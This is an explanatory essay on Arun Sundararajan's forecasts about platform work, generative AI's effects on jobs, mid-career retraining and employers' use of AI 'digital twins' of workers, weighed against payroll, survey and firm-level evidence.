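# Arun Sundararajan on generative AI, automation and the future of jobs

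## Sundararajan's forecast that platforms would replace employment

Arun Sundararajan is a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business who studies how digital technology changes markets and work. His best-known book, *The Sharing Economy* (2016), is about companies such as Uber and Airbnb. Since 2023 he has written and spoken about how generative AI will affect jobs. According to his NYU Stern biography, *Arun Sundararajan*, he also works with technology companies on "strategy, litigation and regulation", advises Walmart and the City of New York among others, and occasionally invests in startups. Analysis Group's *Arun Sundararajan* lists him as an affiliated expert of the consultancy. These ties are relevant because part of his case in 2016 was that people who earn through platforms are in a better position than employees.

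Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or sound after training on large amounts of human work. It can affect jobs through displacement, by taking over tasks so that employers need fewer people for them, or through augmentation, by letting people do more or do things they could not do before. Human capital means the skills and knowledge a person uses to earn money. Sundararajan has recently been concerned with who owns those skills once a machine can copy them. His earlier forecast about platforms started from more tangible capital, such as cars, spare rooms and very small businesses.

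### The crowd in place of the corporation

A platform here is a company that connects buyers with many independent sellers online. Economists traditionally separate the market, where individuals trade, from the firm, where managers direct employees. In an interview with the columnist Fox (2016), *As On-Demand Economy Grows, Professor Sees New Kind of Capitalism Emerging*, Sundararajan described platforms as a hybrid of the two and said companies were still working out how much of each to be. Uber sets the price of a ride and keeps considerable control. Airbnb leaves pricing and the management of rooms largely to its hosts. Etsy, a marketplace for small sellers, interferes very little.

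Large firms had an advantage over individuals because a traveler who knows a hotel chain knows roughly what to expect. Platforms offer a substitute in ratings, reviews and a shared brand, and Sundararajan emphasized these digital trust systems in the talk recorded in CFA Institute's *The Sharing Economy and the Evolution of Crowd-Based Capitalism* (2017). Once strangers trust each other enough to trade, a company no longer needs to employ everyone who serves its customers, and small providers can do the work and still reach a very large market. He calls this crowd-based capitalism, an economy in which "the 'crowd' replaces the corporation at the center of capitalism," as the reporter Badger quotes him in *Two possible visions of the future of work*.

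Sundararajan was optimistic about this shift because someone who rents out a car or runs a home workshop earns partly from an asset they own, while an employee earns only a wage. He also told Fox that employees bargain from a weak position because they have committed all their time to one buyer. In his view, employment looked attractive mainly because unions, minimum-wage laws and employer benefits had been correcting that weakness for decades. He compared every company to a small insurer because it pays a steady salary even when an employee's output varies, and it covers vacations. Independent workers had no equivalent, so he had been calling since 2015 for a safety net that wasn't tied to a job.

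Fox objected that the successful platforms mostly organized work that freelancers already did, such as driving and cleaning, so they had not taken much away from employment. Sundararajan agreed, except about Airbnb, where the apartment accounts for more of the cost than the labor does. But he expected specialized platforms for consultants, salespeople and programmers to become a real alternative to a skilled full-time job, and new technology to bring health care and energy onto platforms. Together with real estate and transportation, he said, that made "something approaching half the economy." He did not expect everything to move to platforms.

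### Splitting jobs into tasks

Automation had a small part in that argument until Sundararajan (2017) linked the two in *The Future of Work*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*. He predicted "a sharp reduction in the traditional employer-employee relationship" and gave two causes, the spread of platforms and the improvement of AI and robotics. He thought each would speed up the other.

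Sundararajan concluded that splitting jobs into tasks bought through platforms would make automation faster, and that the declining power of unions would reinforce the trend. The tasks in a job do not all become cheap to automate at the same time. A bookkeeper (the example is not Sundararajan's) might enter invoices, chase late payers and advise the owner about cash. If software can enter invoices for almost nothing, the owner still needs someone for the rest, so the bookkeeper probably stays. But if the owner already buys invoice entry through a platform, batch by batch, the owner can switch to software as soon as it is good enough.

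Sundararajan did not expect mass unemployment. Farming's share of the US workforce fell from 41 percent in 1900 to under 2 percent in 2000, while industries that had barely existed expanded. Health care alone employed about 12 percent of American workers by the time he wrote. He worried instead about who would receive the income. Following the economist Thomas Piketty, he thought concentrated ownership of capital was the main cause of lasting inequality. If machines do more of the work and a few large organizations own the machines, people who live on wages receive a smaller share of the income even when they can find jobs.

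His remedy was to make workers owners of a tiny slice of society's capital. Most of the workforce would move from full-time jobs to "running a business of one" as micro-entrepreneurs. A young lawyer might run a one-person firm on a legal platform, with AI doing some of the research. Someone in trucking might operate a few autonomous trucks. Over time, machines would provide a growing share of these businesses' inputs, but they would be working for the small owner. He returned to this idea once generative AI had made it more practical. In the article, he also called for new institutions, similar to universities, to help people change occupation in mid-career, and for a safety net suited to independent work.

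Platforms are, awkwardly, both the cause of the trouble and the cure in this account, but their effect depends on what a person brings to them. An Airbnb host brings an apartment, and Sundararajan described that business as relatively immune to displacement. A freelancer who sells data entry on Upwork, a marketplace for online labor, brings only time and skill, and unbundling exposes that kind of worker to displacement. Growth in platform work therefore protects people only if they bring an asset, as the host does. The article leaves it to government policy to settle how a driver without savings would come to own a fleet of autonomous cars, and it proposes no scheme to pay for it.

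### How many people work independently

Sundararajan set no date for his forecast and did not quantify "sharp", so it is hard to test strictly. But if platforms were replacing employment, the share of people who work mainly for themselves should have risen considerably by now.

In 2017, platforms seemed to be replacing employment. Sundararajan charted four surveys, from MBO Partners, the Freelancers Union with Upwork, the McKinsey Global Institute, and the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger. He put the number of independent workers in the United States at 40 million to 68 million, in a labor force of 160 million. Private counts remain as high. CPA Practice Advisor's *38% of American Workers Earn Money From Gig Work* (2026) reports research that found 64 million freelancers.

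Official figures are far lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024), the latest official count, reports that 11.9 million people worked as independent contractors on their main job in July 2023. That was 7.4 percent of employment, up from 6.9 percent in May 2017. Adding on-call workers, temporary agency workers and people supplied by contract firms brings the total to about 10 percent, roughly the same as in 2017 and slightly lower than in 2005.

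Most of the gap comes from what each survey counts as independent work. A teacher who drives for Lyft on two Saturdays a year is an independent worker in a survey that asks about any freelance income, but a teacher in the official headline figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asked about second jobs for the first time in 2023 and found another 1.9 million independent contractors, which narrows the gap only a little. The reference period also matters, because the official questions cover the previous week and can easily miss occasional work. *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, a paper based on a national survey, reports that 1.6 percent of adults did platform work as their primary job in the past week, while 4.4 percent did any platform work in the past six months.

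The government had not run its survey since 2005, so in late 2015 Katz and Krueger put nearly the same questions to an online panel. They found 15.8 percent of workers in alternative arrangements on their main job, up from 10.7 percent ten years earlier. That is about 25 million people in a labor force of 160 million, well short of the bottom of Sundararajan's range. When the government resumed its survey in 2017, it found no rise since 2005.

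Katz and Krueger (2019), in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, went back to find out why. On a comparable basis the gap between the two surveys was 5.3 percentage points, and they could explain a little over 4 of them:

- 2.1 points came from the panel, which contained far too many people with more than one job (13.1 percent, against 5.2 percent in the official monthly survey).
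- 1.5 points came from who answered. In the official survey about half the answers come from another member of the household, who may not know about, or may not mention, a relative's freelance work.
- 0.6 points came from the economy, which was weaker in 2015. People turn to alternative work when ordinary jobs are scarce.

They cut their estimate of the rise between 2005 and 2015 from 5 percentage points to between 1 and 2. They found an upward trend of 0.06 percentage points a year across all the official surveys from 1995 to 2017, after allowing for unemployment. At that rate, a rise of ten points would take more than 160 years.

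The official numbers can miss small jobs because people forget them or do not think of them as jobs. Katz and Krueger tested this on 2,291 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. Of those who said no to the standard question about having more than one job, 61 percent reported some gig or small paid job when asked more specifically. The sample was deliberately weighted toward people who do such work, so the percentage cannot be applied to the country. Survey answers can also overstate gig work. When the government first asked about work found through apps, in 2017, about 3 percent of workers said yes, but the Bureau threw out more than two-thirds of those answers after checking the workers' job descriptions. That left 1.6 million people, or about 1 percent of employment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Over a million Americans rely for income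 on gig work* (2018).

Tax records don't rely on people's memory, and they do show growth. Katz and Krueger cite work by Brett Collins and colleagues showing that the share of earners with income from contract or gig work rose from 9.9 percent in 2000 to 11.8 percent in 2016. Online platforms accounted for more than half of the increase. But most of the new earners made less than $2,500 a year from this work or had it as a second income. The share who earned at least $15,000 and lived mainly from self-employment did not rise noticeably.

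Sundararajan was right that platforms would draw in millions of people, but they have not, at least so far, replaced employment as he forecast. They have added side income to a labor market in which about nine in ten workers remain outside the official categories of alternative employment. He also expected the young to lead the way, citing a survey in which millennials were over-represented among full-time independents. In the 2023 count, 2.2 percent of workers under 25 were independent contractors on their main job, against 11.5 percent of those 55 and over. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Technical Note* warns that the 2023 questions and the month of the survey differed from earlier rounds. July 2023 was also too early to show much effect of generative AI. Another round, with new questions on app-based work, was due in July 2026, according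 to PRIA's *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026), a summary of the government's notice.

### Who gained from platforms

The sociologist Juliet Schor of Boston College, who had studied platform companies with her students since 2011, thinks platform work mostly did not spread ownership in the way Sundararajan hoped, though even a modest amount of it could have. In *After the Gig*, Schor (2020) contrasts the early promises of flexibility, autonomy and a decent income with the exploitation of Uber drivers, racial discrimination and the damage Airbnb did to neighborhoods. In her account, the companies began with some idealism and became ordinary commercial businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reclaiming the Gig Economy* summarizes her finding that their revenue growth often came at the expense of the people doing the work.

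National figures on independent contractors, most of whom don't work through apps, offer some support to each side. In 2023 full-time contractors had median earnings of $949 a week, against $1,132 for full-time workers in traditional arrangements. Differences in age and occupation explain part of this gap. Counting part-timers as well, 74.2 percent of contractors had health insurance from any source, against 84.9 percent of workers in traditional arrangements. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that 80.3 percent of contractors preferred their arrangement and only 8.3 percent wanted a traditional one. Contractors seem to value the independence Sundararajan described, while lacking much of the protection he said they would need.

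Sundararajan had answered criticism like Schor's before her book appeared. In March 2016, in an interview excerpted in NYU Stern's *Professor Arun Sundararajan is interviewed about the future of the sharing economy* (2016), he stressed that a platform can take many forms, depending on who sets prices and whether the workers are contractors or employees. He told Badger that governments could avoid a bad outcome by redesigning benefits and labor protections, perhaps letting independent workers bargain collectively with platforms. In the 2017 article, he predicted less inequality only for countries whose policies produced "authentically decentralized capital ownership". On this view, exploited drivers are evidence of bad governance rather than of a flaw in the platform model.

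That is a fair reading of what he wrote, but it weakens the forecast. A prediction that platforms will spread wealth if governments arrange it gives little indication of what will happen if they don't. Badger noted in 2016 that gig workers were a small minority and that it was unclear how they would gain the power to force a redesign of the safety net. The later counts make her doubt look stronger. She also noted that Uber would welcome society paying for protections that the company would otherwise have to provide.

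Schor accepts Sundararajan's premise about ownership and extends it to the platform itself. A host may own the apartment, but Airbnb gathers the customers and sets the standards, and the host has no vote on either. Schor therefore argued for platforms owned by their users. Schor and Eddy make a similar case for cooperatives, because they think regulation alone, though welcome, would leave the technology's more democratic possibilities unused. They disagree with Sundararajan about which asset a worker has to own, the car or the ride-hailing company.

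Owning something has, if anything, become more important since he wrote. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that labor's share of US output fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. People who live only on wages are therefore drawing on a shrinking share of the total, which is the danger Sundararajan wanted the business of one to guard against. The figure doesn't show how much of the decline is due to platforms or to AI.

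## Job loss, augmentation and changing occupation in mid-career

In 2017 Sundararajan warned that splitting jobs into tasks would make work easier to automate. By 2023 he was also using tasks to explain why generative AI would not put most people out of work. He made that case in two interviews in the months after ChatGPT's release: *Interview Of The Week* in The Innovator, a publication about digital business, and *We Are Just Scratching The Surface* in The Core, an Indian news site.

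### Why a job can outlast some of its tasks

Sundararajan told The Innovator that most jobs combine many tasks, so a computer that suddenly gets much better at one of them does not instantly put everyone in that job out of work. People also had to check the output, because the technology was "rife with inaccuracy". He called ChatGPT a "semi-skilled draft generator" and compared it to drug-discovery software, which proposes more combinations of molecules than people could consider and leaves the rest of the work to them. He also argued that the economy has no fixed amount of work, and that as machines make people more productive, they create more for people to do.

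Sundararajan's examples were of augmentation. Most office workers depend on a colleague to analyze their data, and generative AI would let them write small programs and do it themselves. In places with too few doctors, it would let more people assess patients. He pointed out that health care has grown from almost nothing two centuries ago to a double-digit share of the economy, and that most needs are still unmet.

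Sundararajan told The Core that financial advice has a similar gap. Advisers build close relationships with a few wealthy clients because they can't make a business of answering a few questions for each of many people. An AI adviser could, if customers trusted it. He thought Americans would trust AI with their health sooner than with their money, because they already take medical advice from strangers in white coats, while trust in a financial adviser takes years to build.

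A job's range of tasks can keep an occupation from disappearing, but it doesn't determine how many people the occupation employs. Suppose ten people answer a company's support calls, and software halves the time each call takes. The job survives because the software can't do all of it, but five people can now handle the same calls. The company needs all ten only if the number of calls doubles. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) make the general point that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how strongly demand responds.

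Sundararajan's argument fits health care and financial advice because so many people go without them. It does not fit customer support, since companies don't want more complaints to handle. Data analysis is in between. A sales manager who can now query the company's data without help has gained a skill, but no longer needs the analyst who used to run the queries.

Radiology has tested the argument for longer than any of Sundararajan's own examples. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products with US regulatory clearance, yet radiologists remain in short supply. Besides reading scans, they check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report. Part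 of the demand comes from an aging population, so AI did not necessarily create the extra work, but it has not eliminated the job.

### The jobs he expected AI to hit first

Sundararajan did expect some people to lose out. He told The Core that language models were already good at first drafts, summaries, structured conversation and simple programs. From that he drew a list of workers facing "a serious and immediate threat":

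- people who write simple code for more expert programmers to assemble
- customer support staff
- writers in "the less thoughtful branches of journalism", such as clickbait

Sundararajan thought India was particularly exposed, because a large share of the world's support staff and less advanced programmers work there. He said it was too early for bold predictions about where the losses would fall. He still wanted children to learn programming because of the habits of thought it builds. He wanted the teaching to put more emphasis on concepts such as recursion and less on the syntax of any one language.

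The list was sensible, but what counts as "simple code" was bound to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in AI's score on software engineering benchmarks from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, and the models have improved much more since. Programmers whose work seemed too complex to automate in 2023 may now belong on the list. In customer service, Fortune (2026) describes AI agents taking over routine requests while people move to exceptions, judgment and oversight. That fits Sundararajan's account of tasks shifting from people to AI within a job, though it leaves open how many people a company needs for the exceptions.

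Sundararajan's view of creative work has changed more. In *Invest in Technology With Social Benefits*, a 2016 New York Times piece, he expected the economy to need less training in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and more "design thinking, entrepreneurship and creativity". He also wanted governments to favor AI that expands what people can do, such as AI for medical diagnosis, an example he still used in 2023. But generative AI proved good at producing text, pictures and music, and in 2023 he told The Core that anyone could train a model to write new songs in a band's style that listeners could not tell from the band's own.

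Sundararajan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work*, extended the point to authors and painters. If a machine can imitate a novelist's style, creativity is no longer an obvious refuge from automation. Such imitation doesn't prove that novelists have lost work, and the 2016 forecast was about demand for skills rather than what machines could do. His doubts about STEM have held up better, at least for beginners. Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, a report for the US public radio network NPR, mentions both software developers and marketing managers among the exposed jobs. Technical and creative work both seem to be under pressure.

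The August 29, 2024 essay appears to be his latest extended statement on jobs. CNBC interviewed him in October 2025, but the headline was about AI spending and struggling businesses, according to NYU Stern's *Stern in the News* (2025). He wrote the essay a year before the Stanford economists first published their payroll study, now the most prominent evidence on whether AI is causing job losses.

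### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how far current AI can do or speed up their tasks, and divide them into five groups. Then they compare employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

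They find no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Since late 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others, up from a shortfall of 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

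The shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from layoffs or resignations. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, human resources executives also see the effects of AI mainly in merged roles and avoided hires. Sundararajan's argument doesn't cover this reduction in hiring. He was addressing the fear that machines would take people's jobs, and he has been right on that question so far. But a company can keep every employee, let AI take over part of the work, and not replace the next person who leaves, so a graduate misses out on a job.

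His distinction between displacement and augmentation is visible in payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment declines are concentrated in the first group, while employment in the second is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. They suggest that language models can more easily substitute for knowledge someone has written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than for knowledge that comes from years on the job.

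They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they allow for how much education each occupation requires, so part of it could reflect a general slump in hiring graduates. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country.

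The Harvard economist David Deming doubts that AI is responsible. He told Gaines that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work, because beginners are harder to train remotely. An analysis by the New York Fed supports him, finding that remote work explained more of the rise in young graduates' unemployment than AI did. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* also cites research that found job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022.

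Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. The gap remains when they control for remote work. By November 2022 the exposed occupations had roughly returned to their relative position before the pandemic, so what followed was more than a correction. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, which counts against explanations based on the pandemic or rising interest rates. Deming's point about timing still makes it hard to attribute the whole 19 percent to AI.

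Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, finds no relative rise in unemployment among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. McCrory adds that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's standard list, which is close to Sundararajan's reasoning. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in what he finds. Official statistics also classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had one are missing from every occupation's rate. Unemployment by occupation can therefore look low while beginners are struggling to get in.

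### Companies that adopt AI

If AI were replacing beginners, the companies that use it most should be hiring fewer of them. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) tested this at 21,559 American firms in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*. They matched the finance platform Ramp's records of payments to AI vendors with staff numbers that the data company Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. They then ranked adopters by early AI spending per employee and compared each one with firms that later spent at a similar rate but had not yet started.

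Over the two years after adoption, the top third of spenders employed about 10 percent more people than the comparison firms, and 12 percent more at entry level. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change. Customer service and engineering staff also grew at the heavy spenders, although Sundararajan had listed support staff and some programmers among the threatened workers.

The comparison with later adopters deals with the problem that firms which buy AI were already larger, more technical and faster-growing than firms which never do. But a firm chooses when to start, and one that expects to grow may buy AI and recruit at the same time. The gains are also concentrated in the information sector, and Ramp's customers lean toward technology. Most importantly for Sundararajan's claim about the whole economy, a firm that grows with AI may be taking customers from a competitor that doesn't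 use it, and data on adopters don't include the jobs lost there.

The Stanford and Ramp results can both be true. The Stanford study compares occupations for people under 26, while the Ramp study compares companies and defines entry level by seniority in any occupation. According to NYU Stern's *Recap of the 2026 AI and the Workforce Conference* (2026), Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs, who worked on the Ramp study, reported weaker growth and less entry-level hiring in exposed occupations, while firms that adopt AI often continue to grow. Sundararajan directs one of the centers that hosted the conference.

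Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, offer a possible link between the two. They analyzed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records in 41 countries, and counted a company as an adopter if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI. They looked at adopters' foreign affiliates, presumably because local conditions there are less likely to have driven the parent company's decision to adopt AI. The junior share of these affiliates' workforce fell compared with similar affiliates of other companies, mainly because adopters' affiliates added senior staff and to a lesser extent because they employed fewer juniors.

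The share of junior workers can therefore fall while total employment grows modestly, which fits Sundararajan's forecast better than the Stanford figures alone do. The evidence for that growth is suggestive, and job advertisements are an indirect sign of adoption. Multinational affiliates may also differ from the small firms that employ many young people.

Executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) had seen little effect from AI so far, but expected it to raise productivity by 2.25 percent and cut headcount by 1.2 percent over three years, a reduction far short of mass unemployment. If productivity here means output per worker, these figures imply about 1 percent more output from slightly fewer people. So the executives, like Sundararajan, expect demand to grow, but not by enough to keep everyone employed.

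### A college for people who already have careers

Sundararajan was optimistic about the number of jobs, but not about people keeping the ones they have. He told The Innovator that within two decades hundreds of millions of workers worldwide, including tens of millions in the United States, would have to change occupation in mid-career. He estimated that 80 to 90 percent of these moves would also mean a new employer, and that the transition would be at least twice as big as the one factory automation caused in the twentieth century. He gave no source or method for these figures. He also did not say whether "twice as big" referred to the number of workers, their share of the workforce or the cost, so nobody can really check that comparison.

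In his view, the earlier transition went badly because governments and companies created few opportunities for the factory workers they laid off, and political polarization followed. Retraining alone would not be enough this time. Sundararajan takes the American college as his model, because a degree gives a student much more than courses. He wants an equivalent that is shorter and more focused, for adults who have already worked for years:

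- Short courses would teach the skills of the new occupation.
- Talent discovery would help people find out what else they could do, as students do when they explore careers through clubs.
- Mentoring and peer networks would connect them with people who had already made the same change. This would also build confidence, which he lists as a need of its own.
- A recognized credential would tell employers what the new skills are worth.
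- Job placement would get them to an employer who needs those skills.

He emphasizes the last three so heavily because of the estimate about new employers. An employee who changes roles inside a company already has colleagues, a reputation and a manager who knows their work. Someone who moves to a new company and a new occupation has to rebuild all of that, often while supporting a family.

Sundararajan also advised The Innovator's readers to plan for "transition within", which means training people for other roles in the company, and "transition out", which means preparing them for a new occupation elsewhere. Companies could rotate staff through different roles to get them used to change, and form alliances that make it easier to hire each other's departing workers. He admitted that shareholders have more reason to pay for transition within. He was counting on the public to eventually reward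 companies for supporting transition out, as he thought consumers had come to reward spending on sustainability. That is a weak incentive for a company that is cutting costs, and the next employer would benefit from the training it pays for.

Sundararajan cites no trial of such a bundle in the essay or the interviews, but research on apprenticeships supports parts of it. According to NYU Stern, Jason Jabbari of Washington University in St. Louis presented findings at the NYU conference that apprenticeships and other learning at work can raise earnings substantially and strengthen people's connections to employers. That fits Sundararajan's view that classroom teaching is only one part of what people need. Registered apprenticeships in the United States also combine instruction with a national credential, as he proposes, and they pay a wage from the start. His bundle does not include a wage,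 although he asks how people with a family to support could retrain in a reasonable time. Good results for apprentices in general also do not show that a 45-year-old accountant could change occupation as successfully.

Sam Manning of the research organization GovAI told the conference that many highly exposed workers are well placed to adapt if they lose their jobs, but millions of others are not, particularly in clerical and administrative work. A program open to anyone might fill up with the people who need it least, so Sundararajan's system would probably have to seek out clerical workers.

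The payroll data raise a problem Sundararajan did not discuss. He criticized a system that spends its money on people starting their careers and neglects those in the middle, but so far the shortfall in exposed occupations is among people who are just starting. Irene Chang, a 21-year-old engineering graduate whom Gaines interviewed, had sent about 450 applications since last September, beginning with entry-level data analyst roles, and had no offers. One case cannot show how AI affected hiring. Still, Sundararajan's 2023 example of a skill someone might learn in mid-career was data science. A person who retrains for it has experience that Chang lacks but is also a beginner in the new occupation, and may compete for the same few openings.

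## Who owns a worker's skill once AI can copy it

Retraining pays off only if people keep the income from their new skills, and Sundararajan is not sure they will. In the 2024 essay that proposed a college for mid-career workers, he also asked which parts of their human capital people should own. He had raised the problem in June 2023 in a TEDxGateway talk, posted online as *Can we own our intelligence in the age of AI?* (2025). The question rarely came up until recently, because a company could keep a departing employee's files but not the ability that produced them.

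### How a company could keep an expert's skill

Sundararajan's main concern is the digital twin, an AI system that reproduces how one particular person works. Put together from his essay and interviews, the process runs like this:

1. An expert's ordinary work leaves a record, such as emails, documents, phone calls or video.
2. The employer builds an assistant from that record, perhaps at first to save the expert time on memos and email.
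3. The expert takes another job, and the assistant stays behind.
4. The employer gives the assistant to someone less experienced, who costs less.

In his essay, a company turns the email, Slack and telephone archives of its best sales executives into an assistant for new hires. Cameras on a surgeon's wrists supply training video for surgical robots, and a foundry worker's recorded movements train a robotic twin. Musicians' and authors' work is public, so they may lose income to strangers who imitate it, rather than to an employer.

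Machines have copied workers' movements before. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) describes how early factory automation recorded a machine operator's actions on punched cards or tape and played them back to drive the tools. The economist David Autor said on the podcast The Weekly Show (2026) that companies expected the numerically controlled machines of that era to replace skilled workers, but ended up turning manufacturing workers into programmers.

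How closely an AI system can copy one person is still unclear. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a study that built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from interviews. The twins predicted people's answers to a social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers when asked again. But a twin that can predict someone's opinions may still be unable to close a sale the way that person would.

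Sundararajan became more worried about AI twins of workers over time. In 2023 he told The Innovator that an AI trained on an employee's documents, emails and contracts could answer questions while that person was on vacation. He called such static twins a "short-term band-aid", since no company would want an employee who knew only last year's facts. In 2024, according to Lahiri in *AI will work best with humanity, suggests NYU professor*, he warned that a successor on half the pay might be almost as productive, "because they've got your intellectual capital".

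The two statements are compatible, because in 2023 he was comparing the expert with a twin working alone, and in 2024 with a twin used by another person. That successor can tell the twin about a new product or a lost customer but may not know what to do about it, so the twin can still become outdated, though more slowly than it would alone.

### What a twin could do to an expert's pay

At a hypothetical company, an expert makes 100 units a year for $200,000 and a novice makes 50 for $100,000. Each unit costs $2,000 in pay, so the company has no reason to prefer either worker. With the expert's AI twin, the novice makes 90 units for the same pay, and the cost per unit falls to about $1,111. The expert still makes 100 units and can match that cost only by accepting about $111,000 a year.

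This assumes that all units are equally good, that the twin doesn't help the expert, that it costs nothing to run, and that the company can hire enough novices at the old wage. If the twin cost $80,000 a year for each novice, the saving would disappear. The saving also shrinks as the twin becomes outdated. When the novice's output falls to 70 units, the expert can ask for about $143,000, and when it falls back to 50, the expert can ask for $200,000 again.

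The expert's loss also depends on what other employers can do. The twin stayed at the old company, so a rival without one would still pay the expert $200,000. Experts' pay in general would fall only if many employers had comparable twins, or if the first company's lower costs pushed down the price of the product.

### A test in customer support

The best evidence that AI can pass skill from experts to novices comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version of the paper in 2025.

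The company's AI supplier trained an assistant on past chats, labeled by how well they had gone and whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents got it at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because the supplier could train only a few agents at a time. The economists could therefore compare each agent's change in output with that of colleagues who didn't have the assistant yet, adjusting for experience.

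Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. New agents with the assistant resolved about 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. Weaker agents also began to word their chats more like the strongest agents, although changes in what customers asked about could explain part of that.

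This supports the part of Sundararajan's argument about novices, but the effect is smaller than he feared. A 36 percent gain would raise the hypothetical novice from 50 units to 68, and the expert could then compete at about $147,000 rather than $111,000. The assistant ran on language models far weaker than today's, so the gain might be larger now.

One result suggests that agents did learn from the AI assistant, contrary to Sundararajan's expectation that new hires would reproduce experts' strategies "without actually understanding or learning them". Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied outages, when the assistant stopped making suggestions. Agents still finished chats faster than they had before they ever used it, and the improvement was greater after more months of use. However, it appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely, and the estimates are noisy.

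Top agents supplied many of the best examples but gained little from the AI trained on them. The share of issues they resolved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly, perhaps because accepting an adequate suggestion was easier than writing a better reply. The economists had no data on individual pay, so they could not tell whether top agents' relative earnings fell. They asked whether companies should pay workers for providing training data.

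### When it pays to train your own twin

An expert who sees this coming might refuse to cooperate. Lahiri's report mentions that high performers might hold back some of what they know to stay attractive to their next employer. Wu and Sundararajan modeled that idea mathematically and found that the worker's best choice is less obvious than it seems.

In their model, a manager sees whether a task succeeds but not how hard the worker tried, so the manager pays a bonus for success. The chance of success is *p* if the worker makes an effort and *q* if the worker leaves everything to the twin, and effort has a cost of *c*. Effort is worthwhile only if the bonus multiplied by the extra chance of success, *p* − *q*, is at least *c*, so the smallest bonus that works is *c* / (*p* − *q*). With that bonus, the worker's average gain after subtracting the cost of effort is *cq* / (*p* − *q*).

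Training the twin raises *p* and *q* and lowers *c*. The figures below are invented, but they follow the model's formulas.

| | *p* | *q* | *c* | Bonus | Worker's average gain | Manager keeps the worker if success is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | $10,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Twin becomes much better alone | 90% | 60% | $9,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 | $90,000 |
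| Twin mainly makes the work easier | 90% | 45% | $6,000 | $13,333 | $6,000 | $26,667 |

When the twin mainly makes the work easier, the worker is worse off because the manager can offer a smaller bonus. When the twin becomes much better by itself, the worker gains, since a manager who wants real effort has to pay more for it. But the worker can also lose the job. If success is worth $70,000 more than failure, the manager would have employed the worker before the training but will use the twin alone afterward. The risk of losing the job is therefore highest in work where quality matters little. Wu and Sundararajan contrast a meme on a blog with surgery, where even a slightly worse robot could do great harm.

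They then consider a worker who thinks only about the present. That worker trains the twin as fully as possible, and loses the job in the next period if the twin has become good enough. If the twin becomes outdated without new training, the company may have to rehire the worker. The model predicts a cycle of occasional rehiring to update the twin, a form of the 2023 "band-aid" that does the worker little good.

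The model leaves out the cheaper successor, since the manager's only alternative to the expert is the twin alone. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) comes closer to that part of the warning. In its model, AI makes satisfactory work so easy that motivating excellent work becomes too expensive, and companies replace well-paid, demanding jobs with low-paid, easy ones. They may do so even when the better jobs would create more total value. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how often this happens.

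### Giving workers a claim on the copy

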